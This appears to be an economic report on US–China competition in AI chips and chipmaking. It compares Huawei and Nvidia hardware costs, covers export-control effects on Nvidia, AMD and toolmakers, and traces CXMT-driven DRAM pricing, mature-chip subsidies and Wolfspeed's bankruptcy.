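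Huawei's chips probably perform worse relative to Nvidia's than these specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, while its specifications imply 76%. Nvidia's software is more mature and wastes less of the chip's capacity.

The $20,000 price may also be too low. In September 2026, demand in China exceeded supply by so much that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Nvidia's price includes a large profit, which is a cost to an American AI company, but for the United States as a whole, much of it is a transfer from that company's owners to Nvidia's shareholders.

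Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its first big attempt, the CloudMatrix 384 of 2025, joined 384 of its 910C chips with optical links and used about four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. SemiAnalysis argued at the time that using more power made sense for a country with plenty of electricity. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will join 8,192 chips.

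About 1,210 B300s, or 17 racks, would match a SuperPoD's 4-bit speed. At the assumed prices, they would cost $49 million, against $164 million for Huawei's chips. Matching the SuperPoD's memory bandwidth would take 4,096 B300s, which would cost the same as Huawei's chips. These figures exclude the network, where the SuperPoD's size is a disadvantage. Any two chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, but distant chips in a SuperPoD share links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much any congestion slows the system.

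### A data centre in each country

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre and running it for three years. The analysis dates from early 2026, when the CloudMatrix 384 was still Huawei's best system. It sets aside power for cooling and ordinary processors and allocates the remaining 312 megawatts to accelerators.

To measure performance, ChinaTalk assumes that each byte fetched from memory supports 200 operations. Under this assumption, memory bandwidth keeps every system below its advertised speed, so the comparison is effectively one of bandwidth. The table uses ChinaTalk's inputs and gives speed in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second).

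| | US, Nvidia GB200 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable petaflops | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
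| Cost per petaflop | $41,700 | $54,500 | $73,400 |

The Chinese site with Huawei hardware costs a third less than the American one but delivers only half the compute, so each unit of compute costs 31% more. A Chinese site with H200s would deliver more compute than the Huawei site, but by ChinaTalk's totals it would cost 76% more per petaflop than the American site. Even at the lowest H200 price ChinaTalk considers plausible, $322,500 for a server of eight instead of $450,000, the gap is 36%, still wider than with Huawei hardware. These figures contradict ChinaTalk's conclusion that H200s would let China reach a similar amount of compute per dollar to the United States.

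The ranking of the American and Huawei sites depends on hardware prices. ChinaTalk uses $2.6 million for an Nvidia rack and $8 million for a CloudMatrix. If the Nvidia rack cost $4.1 million instead, or the CloudMatrix $4.8 million, the two sites would tie.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article noted that Jensen Huang of Nvidia usually puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $40 billion to $60 billion, whereas the article's American figures come to $26 billion. Networks and power equipment may account for some of the difference, and a Chinese site needs those too. If hardware cost twice ChinaTalk's estimate in both countries, the Chinese site would still cost about 35% more per petaflop.

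The three-year horizon assigns the full cost of the building to the first set of chips, although the building will outlast them. This favours China because its largest savings are in construction. Spreading the building's cost over 15 years raises China's cost penalty from 31% to 37%.

### Whether cheap power makes up for weaker chips

China has an advantage in electricity, though not because of its price. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's power boom could help it narrow the AI gap with the US.

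ChinaTalk estimates that industrial users pay 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States. Electricity makes up only about 5.5% of the total cost at both the American site and the Huawei site. That share would be lower if hardware is more expensive than ChinaTalk assumes, and would rise to about 10% if the chips last six years instead of three.

Huawei's systems also use so much more power that, despite China's lower electricity price, each petaflop needs about $2,960 of electricity over three years at the Chinese site, compared with $2,290 at the American one. If Chinese electricity were free, compute at the Huawei site would still cost 24% more than at the American site, so electricity discounts for data centres that use domestic chips can't close the gap by themselves.

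For arithmetic, the result is similar with the newer chips. Over three years at the same prices and 60% load, electricity costs about $3,400 per H100-equivalent for the 950DT and $1,100 for the Nvidia rack, which widens the $24,000 gap in chip prices. For work limited by memory bandwidth, electricity costs are much closer, at about $420 and $360 per 1,000 gigabytes a second. Cheap power nearly offsets the 950DT's extra consumption for this work, but that extra consumption would cost little anyway.

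Abundant power matters more for letting a company start sooner than for lowering its electricity bill. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, reported Huang's view that China is much faster than the United States at building large projects. If the American site's $5.6 billion of accelerators sat idle for one of their three useful years while the owner waited for a grid connection, the loss would be about $1.9 billion, more than three times the site's electricity bill for all three years. A careful owner would order the chips later to avoid this loss, but would then get the compute later too.

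Electricity supply can also limit how much the United States builds, whatever the price. Nvidia's efficient chips then become more valuable because they produce more compute per megawatt. China can use inefficient chips if it has enough of them.

### The Horinger site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has ample power but is short of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its compute from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on each roof and worked out how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the servers inside can use. Colour smears on some cooling fans in the images showed that the blades were turning, a sign that the building was in use.

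Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three were operating, and Epoch AI puts their actual load at 170 megawatts because about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 of its 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent in total to 81,000 H100s.

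Horinger has roughly 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2's compute.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, though Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it. By August 2026 it had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Eight more sites like it would have used up nearly all the remaining supply, however much electricity was available.

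The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 for a rack of GB200s. It also gives some idea of how fast China builds. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Each building has taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, somewhat faster than Huang's figure of about three years for an American data centre.

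Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger cost $6.4 billion is less useful for comparing countries. Epoch's figures work out to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so they appear to be based on a standard rate rather than on what Huawei paid.

### What it costs to make the chips in Arizona

American buyers can get the best accelerators, but their processor dies have mostly come from Taiwan. Moving production to TSMC's factories in Arizona raises the cost, and estimates of the increase range from under 10% to 50%.

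The highest estimate came from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, who said in 2022 that chips cost about 50% more to make in the United States. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that building a factory and running it for ten years costs about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives, which were then more generous in Asia. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost her company between 5% and 20% more. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, put the extra cost of processing a wafer below 10%.

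TechInsights reasons that chipmaking machines cost about the same everywhere and account for more than two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, while labour accounts for less than 2%. This is convincing for a factory running smoothly at full capacity, but a new factory spreads the cost of its machines over fewer wafers and employs people who are still learning.

TSMC's guidance to investors is consistent with this. In 2025 it said its new overseas factories would initially lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points a year. Its production costs were then about 41 cents per dollar of sales. If the overseas plants accounted for a tenth of sales and charged the same prices, they would cost 50% to 75% more to run than the Taiwanese ones. If they accounted for a fifth, they would cost about 25% to 35% more. These figures also cover factories outside the United States, and TSMC expected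 the reduction in its margin to grow later.

Su's figure is the best guide for a buyer because it describes what a customer pays. But even Chang's figure makes little difference for an accelerator. If an advanced wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 large dies, of which 70% work, each good die costs $476, and the two in an accelerator cost about $950.

| Arizona premium | Added cost per accelerator | Share of a $40,000 price |
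|---|---|---|
| 5% | $48 | 0.1% |
| 10% | $95 | 0.2% |
| 20% | $190 | 0.5% |
| 50% | $476 | 1.2% |

The premium matters more for cheap chips. If the wafer made up half the price of a simple car controller, a 20% premium would raise that price by 10%, and the carmaker would have good reason to buy elsewhere.

The tax credit could cover much of the extra cost. If plant and machines make up two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, a 35% credit on them is worth up to 23% of that cost, which is above the top of Su's range. Taxpayers, rather than AMD or Nvidia, would then pay the premium. The additional labour and materials that an American factory needs would still be a real cost to the country.

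A die made in Arizona still needs HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, and advanced packaging, which TSMC has concentrated in Taiwan, to become a complete accelerator. As long as the dies have to cross the Pacific for packaging, the United States pays the premium but couldn't finish an accelerator during a blockade of Taiwan.

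## Company accounts: sales lost and gained in AI chips and chipmaking tools

Nvidia's Chinese revenue tripled in the two years after the United States first restricted exports of the company's best chips. Nvidia's and AMD's annual reports give these figures for customers in China and Hong Kong.

| Year | Nvidia's China revenue | Share of Nvidia's total | AMD's China revenue | Share of AMD's total |
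|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% | $4.1 billion | 25% |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21% | $5.2 billion | 22% |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $3.4 billion | 15% |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $6.2 billion | 24% |

Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so its 2024 figure runs to January 2025. The totals include graphics cards for gamers, and most of AMD's Chinese sales are ordinary processors. The figures still show that the early controls didn't stop Nvidia from selling to China. It designed slower chips that stayed within each new limit, and Chinese AI companies bought them. China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved mainly because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

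### The H20 write-down and the government's share

In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20, the slower accelerator that Nvidia was then selling in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the resulting multibillion-dollar inventory charge as a visible cost of the controls. Nvidia recorded the charge at $4.5 billion, for chips it had already made and supplies it had already promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. It said the rule cost it $2.5 billion of sales in the rest of the quarter and about $8 billion in the next.

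AMD wrote off about $800 million on the MI308, its chip for China. In the last quarter of 2025, it sold $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed $360 million of the write-off. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed a smaller amount, $180 million.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in return for export licences. The government collected little, if anything, from Nvidia, which sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. A 15% share of that is $7.5 million. The same share of AMD's $390 million in sales would have been about $59 million. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

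For the H200, Washington replaced the revenue share with the 25% import tariff. If customs officers value the chips at their sale price, the tariff takes $25 from a $100 sale. On a chip that costs $25 to make, Nvidia then earns $50 in China, compared with $75 on the same sale without the tariff. Nvidia would have to charge Chinese customers a third more to earn the same amount. To the extent that they pay more, the United States gains at China's expense. Otherwise, the tariff transfers money from Nvidia's shareholders to the Treasury.

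### What Nvidia sold to China in 2026

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That would make about a million in all. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, had independently estimated the same maximum under the January rule. At $40,000 each, a million chips would have brought in $40 billion.

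Deliveries began only in August, when Beijing let in a limited number of chips under its own import licences. James reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre sales in China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. ChinaTalk's server prices imply roughly $40,000 to $56,000 per chip, or about 43,000 to 60,000 H200s in total. This is consistent with Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On these numbers, Chinese buyers took about 5% of what Washington had approved.

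The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $40,000 each, they would be worth $24 billion, ten times the sales it reported. Nvidia may not have booked them as Chinese sales, or the count may be too high.

Reported sales also miss chips that reached China without a licence. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, as in a current Nvidia rack, that is around 750,000 chips. Nvidia was paid for them, but its accounts would list the revenue under other countries. The fall in its reported Chinese sales therefore overstates what the controls cost it.

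### When a lost sale costs little

The damage from a lost sale depends on what happens to the chip. Suppose Nvidia loses Chinese orders for 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, and each chip costs $10,000 to make.

| What happens to the chips | Profit lost |
|---|---|
| Nvidia never makes them | $3 billion |
| Nvidia sells them elsewhere at $36,000 | $0.4 billion |
| Nvidia has already made them and can't sell them | $4 billion |

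The revenue lost in China is $4 billion in every row. The H20's situation in 2025 was close to the bottom row, because Nvidia had designed the chip for China and few other customers wanted one that slow. The H200 is a standard product, so Nvidia can usually sell it to someone else, or sell them whatever its suppliers could make instead.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up 2% of the 2026 figure. If China had kept its 2024 share of 13% and sales elsewhere had been the same, China would have bought about $17 billion of Nvidia's products that quarter, up to $14.5 billion more than it did. (Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for the company that year, or $12.5 billion a quarter.) At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%,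 the extra $14.5 billion would have earned it $11 billion if it could have made the additional chips, and almost nothing if it could not.

Unmet demand from other buyers is better evidence of which is closer than Nvidia's doubled revenue, since Nvidia might have grown even faster with China. In a speech on 1 December, Kress said that demand still exceeded supply despite the new export controls, and kept the forecast of about 75% revenue growth in the next financial year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026). An executive has reasons to sound confident, but rental prices also suggest a shortage, because owners can't usually raise the rent on old designs when chips are plentiful. Kress told investors that customers renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the four-year-old family that includes the H200, were paying up to twice the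 original price, and that the price of renting a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch (call transcribed in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026).

Nvidia's lost profit in that quarter was therefore probably much closer to zero than to $11 billion. American cloud companies may have gained, because they faced less competition for the chips.

This argument weakens over longer periods. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. This increase suggests that Nvidia's chip supply isn't fixed, and with reliable Chinese demand the company might have booked more factory space a year or two earlier. The cost would also rise sharply if AI spending fell, because Nvidia would then have spare chips and no Chinese buyers for them.

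Chinese programmers who move to Huawei's software may not switch back, even if the controls end. Company accounts don't include a value for this additional loss.

### Chinese designers' sales and profits

The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese designers supplied about 30% of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2024 and 41% in 2025. Nvidia still had 55% in 2025, with about 2.2 million cards, and AMD had 4%. Huawei sold about 812,000 cards, roughly half of the Chinese designers' total, followed by Alibaba's chip unit with 265,000.

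In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero, far below IDC's figure. He was referring to advanced AI chips at the time, while IDC covered a whole year and included weaker cards. IDC also counts a small card for running models the same as a large one for training them, so its figures don't measure share of computing power.

Huawei is the largest Chinese seller and the hardest to study, because it isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish revenue or profit for its Ascend business. If its cards sold for $10,000 to $20,000 on average, 812,000 of them would bring in $8 billion to $16 billion. Huawei's total revenue in 2025 was about 880 billion yuan, or $124 billion, so accelerators were still a small part of its business, which is mostly phones and network equipment.

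Listed designers publish more. These are approximate figures from their reports, in billions of yuan.

| Company | Revenue, 2024 | Profit, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 1.2 | −0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| MetaX | 0.7 | −1.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Moore Threads | 0.4 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Cambricon's revenue grew about sixfold in a year, which turned its loss into a healthy profit. Nvidia still takes in more in a day than Cambricon did in all of 2025. Cambricon also depends on a few buyers, and a single customer made up 79% of its sales in 2024. MetaX and Moore Threads more than doubled their revenue but still lost money, because designing an accelerator costs about the same whether a company sells ten thousand or a million.

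### American controls or Chinese steering

Both governments pushed Chinese buyers away from Nvidia, but not at the same time, and the timing allows a rough split.

Until mid-2025 the pressure came mostly from Washington. Beijing encouraged the use of domestic chips, particularly in state-owned companies, but private companies could buy whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell, and they bought $17.1 billion of its products in the year to January 2025. If Chinese designers had about 5% of the market in 2022, a guess based on Huang's figure for Nvidia, their share rose by 25 percentage points by 2024 and another 11 in 2025. About two-thirds of the rise therefore came before Beijing began to press private buyers hard. The controls account for at most that much of the rise, since Chinese designers were also improving and collecting subsidies in those years.

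In July 2025 Washington said it would license the H20 again. Chinese regulators responded by questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from ordering it. As a result, Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s in a quarter, compared with $4.6 billion in the last quarter before the ban. Nvidia blamed the shortfall on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. A year later, Washington approved the sale of about a million H200s, and Beijing let in perhaps 50,000. Since the second half of 2025, Beijing's restrictions have limited sales of chips of this class more than Washington's have. Washington still decides whether China can buy Blackwell chips, and nobody knows how Beijing would treat them if Washington allowed the sales.

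Neither policy can raise Huawei's output by itself, because Huawei is short of working dies and HBM rather than orders. The restrictions let Chinese designers charge more now and give them enough confidence in future orders to pay for expansion. But the restrictions also hurt Chinese AI companies, which go without compute in the meantime.

### Training and serving models on Chinese chips

Chinese companies now use domestic accelerators to train AI models, the hardest work, as well as for the easier job of answering users. In early December 2026 the state-owned China Telecom released Xing 4.1 Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The company used 8,192 Huawei 910C chips and Huawei's software for every stage from first training to serving. Its engineers raised the training speed by 15% to 30% by fitting the model and the training system to the chip. The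 Korean news report *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) cites the Chinese state newspaper Global Times for these details.

DeepSeek found that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, which would make the cluster equivalent to roughly 4,900 H100s, or about 6% of the compute at Huawei's Horinger site. In June, the food-delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat 2.0 model on a much larger system of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance has also completed the main training run of its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips.

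These cases show that Chinese hardware and software can support long training runs, which was in doubt two years earlier, but not that they can do so cheaply. Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, said a shortage of compute was the biggest constraint on its M4 model, which he scored 50 out of 100. Supporting many kinds of chip also raises developers' software costs. FlagOS, a system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is meant to reduce these costs by letting one model run on 35 chips from 21 manufacturers. The large number of chips suggests that Chinese designers are duplicating a good deal of work.

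### Chinese subsidies as foreign toolmakers' revenue

American toolmakers were gaining Chinese customers while American chip designers were losing them. A chip factory spends most of its budget on tools, and Chinese factories still buy most of theirs abroad. If a state-backed factory costs $10 billion and spends $7.5 billion of that on tools, 85% of them foreign, about $6.4 billion leaves China. At a gross margin of around 50%, foreign toolmakers earn about $3.2 billion before research and overheads.

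China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the equipment industry's association. The 2024 figure was 42% of the world total. The table uses the annual reports of three of the largest suppliers to show how dependent they became on sales to China.

| China's share of sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
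|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands), machines only | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| Applied Materials (US) | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research (US) | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |

The American companies' financial years end in October and June, so the columns don't cover exactly the same periods. The three companies' Chinese sales in 2024 were about €10.2 billion, $10.1 billion and $6.2 billion, respectively. China's share of revenue was even higher at Japan's Tokyo Electron, at nearly half in the spring of that year.

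Subsidies can't explain all of this. China bought about $115 billion of equipment in those three years, while the industry estimates that China's chip subsidies totaled $142 billion over the decade to 2023. Foreign companies with factories in China, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, made some of the purchases. The controls also led Chinese factories to buy machines early in case Washington or The Hague banned them, so some of the purchases in the 2024 peak would otherwise have come in later years.

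The causes of the decline since then include the controls and earlier stockpiling by factories. Applied Materials estimated that the December 2024 rules would cost it about $400 million of sales in the following year. Before Washington suspended the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, Applied expected it to cost $600 million in its 2026 financial year, about 2% of its revenue. Applied's total revenue still rose from $27.2 billion to $28.4 billion, because higher sales elsewhere more than offset the fall in China. ASML told investors in January 2026 to expect China to provide only about 20% of its revenue that year.

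Chinese toolmakers are also winning orders. Naura, the largest, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024, and its sales grew by another third in the first nine months of 2025. Revenue at AMEC, which makes etching machines, rose from 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024 and about 12.4 billion in 2025. Both companies are profitable, unlike most Chinese accelerator designers. Their combined 2024 revenue was about $5.4 billion, or 11% of what chip factories in China spent on equipment. The share is slightly lower if Naura's sales to other industries are excluded.

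Beijing is influencing these orders too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. In the $10 billion factory above, that requirement would cut foreign toolmakers' sales from $6.4 billion to $3.75 billion. It might also leave the factory with worse machines. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace, so ASML probably has less to lose than Applied Materials or Lam, whose etching and deposition machines have closer Chinese substitutes.

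Sales to Chinese factories helped pay for research at American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, and gave the factories machines they couldn't have bought in China. Tighter export controls on tools end both benefits, which is why toolmakers have tended to oppose controls that their own governments defend on security grounds.

### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled between the rule of 19 November 2026 and early December. The total combines delays and cancellations, and the summary does not break it down by company or country.

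The $12.58 billion total is also a poor measure of lost profit. Cloud contracts often last several years. If these averaged five, the total would be about $2.5 billion a year. An operator that found a new tenant at the same rent after three months would lose about a twentieth of the contract's value. If every operator did so, the combined loss would be about $0.6 billion. Rents are rising, so many operators should find new tenants, though those in countries that now need a licence may struggle to get chips at all.

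The disruption went well beyond the large contracts that the rule covers. Some sellers of Nvidia chips told specialist AI cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A seller has little to gain from a small Chinese tenant and a lot to lose from a violation, particularly when other buyers are waiting.

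Nanos and colleagues collect reports of similar caution further along the supply chain. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues value the trade involved at $11 billion or more in 2026. They infer this figure from customs categories that also include ordinary servers, so it could be much too high or too low, and it probably overlaps with the $12.58 billion.

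So far the costs have fallen mainly on Southeast Asian operators, their lenders and the Chinese companies that rented from them. Nvidia's forecast didn't change. In China, investors expected domestic suppliers to gain, though share prices reflected hopes rather than orders. Shares in several packaging and equipment companies rose by the daily limit of 20% on 30 November, and leading model developers said they would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training models at home and serving them from abroad, which would use scarce domestic chips for training, where they are least competitive.

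## Market prices of memory, older chips and refined minerals

Subsidies and export restrictions change prices for buyers far beyond the companies that governments target. Other factors also move prices, so a price change alone isn't enough to identify its cause, but sales volumes can help. If prices fall while sales rise, supply has usually grown. If both fall, demand has probably weakened.

### Cheap memory in 2024

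CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers. The city government of Hefei, where CXMT is based, was an early backer. CXMT roughly tripled its capacity between 2022 and 2024, to about 200,000 wafers a month, and lost about 32 billion yuan over those three years. By late 2024 it was reportedly selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM, for about half what its Korean rivals charged.

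TrendForce tracks what computer makers pay for a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip under monthly contracts.

| Month | Price |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | $2.10 |
| November 2024 | $1.35 |
| June 2025 | $2.60 |
| September 2025 | $6.30 |
| December 2025 | $9.30 |

CXMT can't have caused all of the 36% fall in 2024, because phone and computer makers were also using up memory they had bought earlier. Prices fell less for DDR5, a newer type that CXMT had barely begun to sell. This suggests that Chinese supply helped push DDR4 prices down, although DDR5 also had stronger demand from data centres.

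Buyers everywhere gained from the low prices of 2024, at the expense of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The three companies then planned to stop making DDR4, which had become much less profitable, and CXMT also shifted production from DDR4 to DDR5. Customers who still needed DDR4 competed for the remaining supply. The low prices therefore probably contributed to the shortage of 2025.

### The shortage, and whether CXMT helps American buyers

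AI was the larger cause of the shortage. Data centres need both HBM and ordinary server memory, and Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5. If a company moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, the HBM replaces only about a third of the lost DDR5 bits, so the company's total output falls by about 7%.

World DRAM sales reached about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%*. Shipment volume rose only about 4%, so nearly all the growth came from higher prices. The average price reached $1.90 a gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte. At that price, 2,000 gigabytes of memory for an AI server costs about $30,000, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

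Most of the money went to Samsung (38% of sales), SK Hynix (29%) and Micron (21%). Micron's share was about $42 billion, so part of what American data-centre owners paid went to an American company. CXMT had 9% of sales, up from 5% a year earlier, and a gross margin of 89.5%. Li (2026) reported in *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* that the company expected a net profit of at least 131 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year. That is about four times its losses from 2022 to 2024.

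These profits support Goldberg and colleagues' objection that early losses don't prove a state investment was a subsidy. But investors who backed CXMT in its early years couldn't have counted on a shortage this severe.

CXMT's memory is no longer a bargain. Shilov (2026) reports in *Chinese CXMT DRAM doesn't look like the budget savior many were expecting* that when modules containing its chips reached the market in July 2026, their prices still followed those of the three larger makers. A company that can sell everything it makes has little reason to offer a discount, even if subsidies helped build its factories.

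Trade barriers also discourage American buyers. The United States charges a 50% tariff on Chinese chips, and from December 2027 federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from CXMT. CXMT could easily absorb the tariff at current prices. At its gross margin, a chip that sells for $10 costs about $1.05 to make. It could charge an American importer $6.67, which the tariff would raise to $10, and still have a gross margin of 84%. But it would earn more by selling the chip in China for $10. If a glut cut the market price to $1.50, CXMT would have to charge the importer $1, which is less than the chip costs to make.

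American buyers can benefit from CXMT without buying from it, because a Chinese company that buys from CXMT leaves more Korean and American memory for everyone else. If each 1% rise in price reduces the amount of memory people want by 0.5%, and other makers can't expand quickly, removing CXMT's 9% of supply would raise the world price by about 21%. Customers of the other makers would then pay about $38 billion more in a quarter. This is an upper estimate of CXMT's effect, since its rivals would probably have built more factories if it had never existed. US controls on chipmaking tools slow CXMT's expansion and therefore raise the price of memory for American data centres.

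CXMT expected DRAM supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*). It plans ten factories, most due within about two years. A former president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya told EconoTimes that they could push contract prices down (*China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices*, 2026). Estimates of CXMT's future value range from $160 billion to $1.1 trillion (Yang, 2026, *CXMT listing fuels concerns over DRAM prices and global memory competition*), so investors disagree widely about how much of the market it can take.

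The expansion of Chinese memory capacity now depends less on the state because memory buyers around the world are, in effect, helping to pay for it. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that CXMT's profit for nine months was about 40% of the third phase of the Big Fund, and that this gives the company more to spend on newer products, including HBM.

### Mature chips

TrendForce projected that China's share of the world's mature foundry capacity would rise from 31% in 2023 to 39% in 2027. *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (Ho, 2025) attributes much of this growth to competition among local governments. Each supports its own companies, including some that would struggle without subsidies, and the extra output lowers prices in China and abroad. Ho therefore argues that the expansion is not a plan by Beijing to flood the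 world with chips, but the lower prices hurt foreign rivals regardless of intent.

In 2015 Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry, set up a joint venture called Nexchip with the city of Hefei. Nexchip later undercut Powerchip in display chips, which had been one of Powerchip's main businesses.

Whether a country gains from the lower prices depends on whose sales the Chinese company takes. Suppose American appliance makers buy 10 million controllers a year at $1 each, and Chinese competition cuts the price to $0.80. Each controller costs an American chipmaker $0.70 to make.

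| Previous supplier | Gain to American buyers | Loss to American chipmaker | Net effect on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company that matches the new price | $2 million | $2 million | 0 |
| American company that loses all the orders | $2 million | $3 million | −$1 million |
| Taiwanese company | $2 million | 0 | +$2 million |

The second row assumes that the American chipmaker has no other use for its factory. The United States probably falls between the second and third rows, because American companies such as Texas Instruments make many of these chips themselves, while others rely on Asian foundries.

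The OECD found no significant increase in productivity or profitability from subsidies among the companies in its database. The OECD suggests that recipients gained market share by cutting prices, which helps buyers at first but may discourage rivals from investing. The data cover 15 industries, so the findings may not hold for chips, where learning by doing is stronger than in steel or cement.

The low prices may not last. Ho notes that the central government has warned against price wars and encouraged companies to merge and coordinate prices. SMIC had already raised its wafer prices by the summer of 2026.

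### Silicon carbide and Wolfspeed

Silicon carbide is a material used in chips that handle high voltages in electric cars, chargers and some data-centre power supplies. Wolfspeed, based in North Carolina, was the largest producer of silicon-carbide wafers. It once charged about $1,500 for a standard 6-inch wafer. By 2024, Chinese suppliers offered similar wafers for $500 or less.

TrendForce estimated that global revenue from these wafers fell 9% in 2024, to $1.04 billion. Prices fell much more than 9%, so the volume sold must have grown. Weak demand from carmakers therefore can't be the only reason for the lower prices.

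Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 with about $6.5 billion of debt. Its revenue had fallen by only 6% in its last financial year, from $807 million to $758 million. It had borrowed heavily to build factories in New York and North Carolina, expecting more demand from electric cars than it got. Cheap Chinese wafers were probably only part of the cause. Without Chinese competition, Wolfspeed's sales might have grown enough to support the debt, but the company had also been slow to bring its New York factory up to full production.

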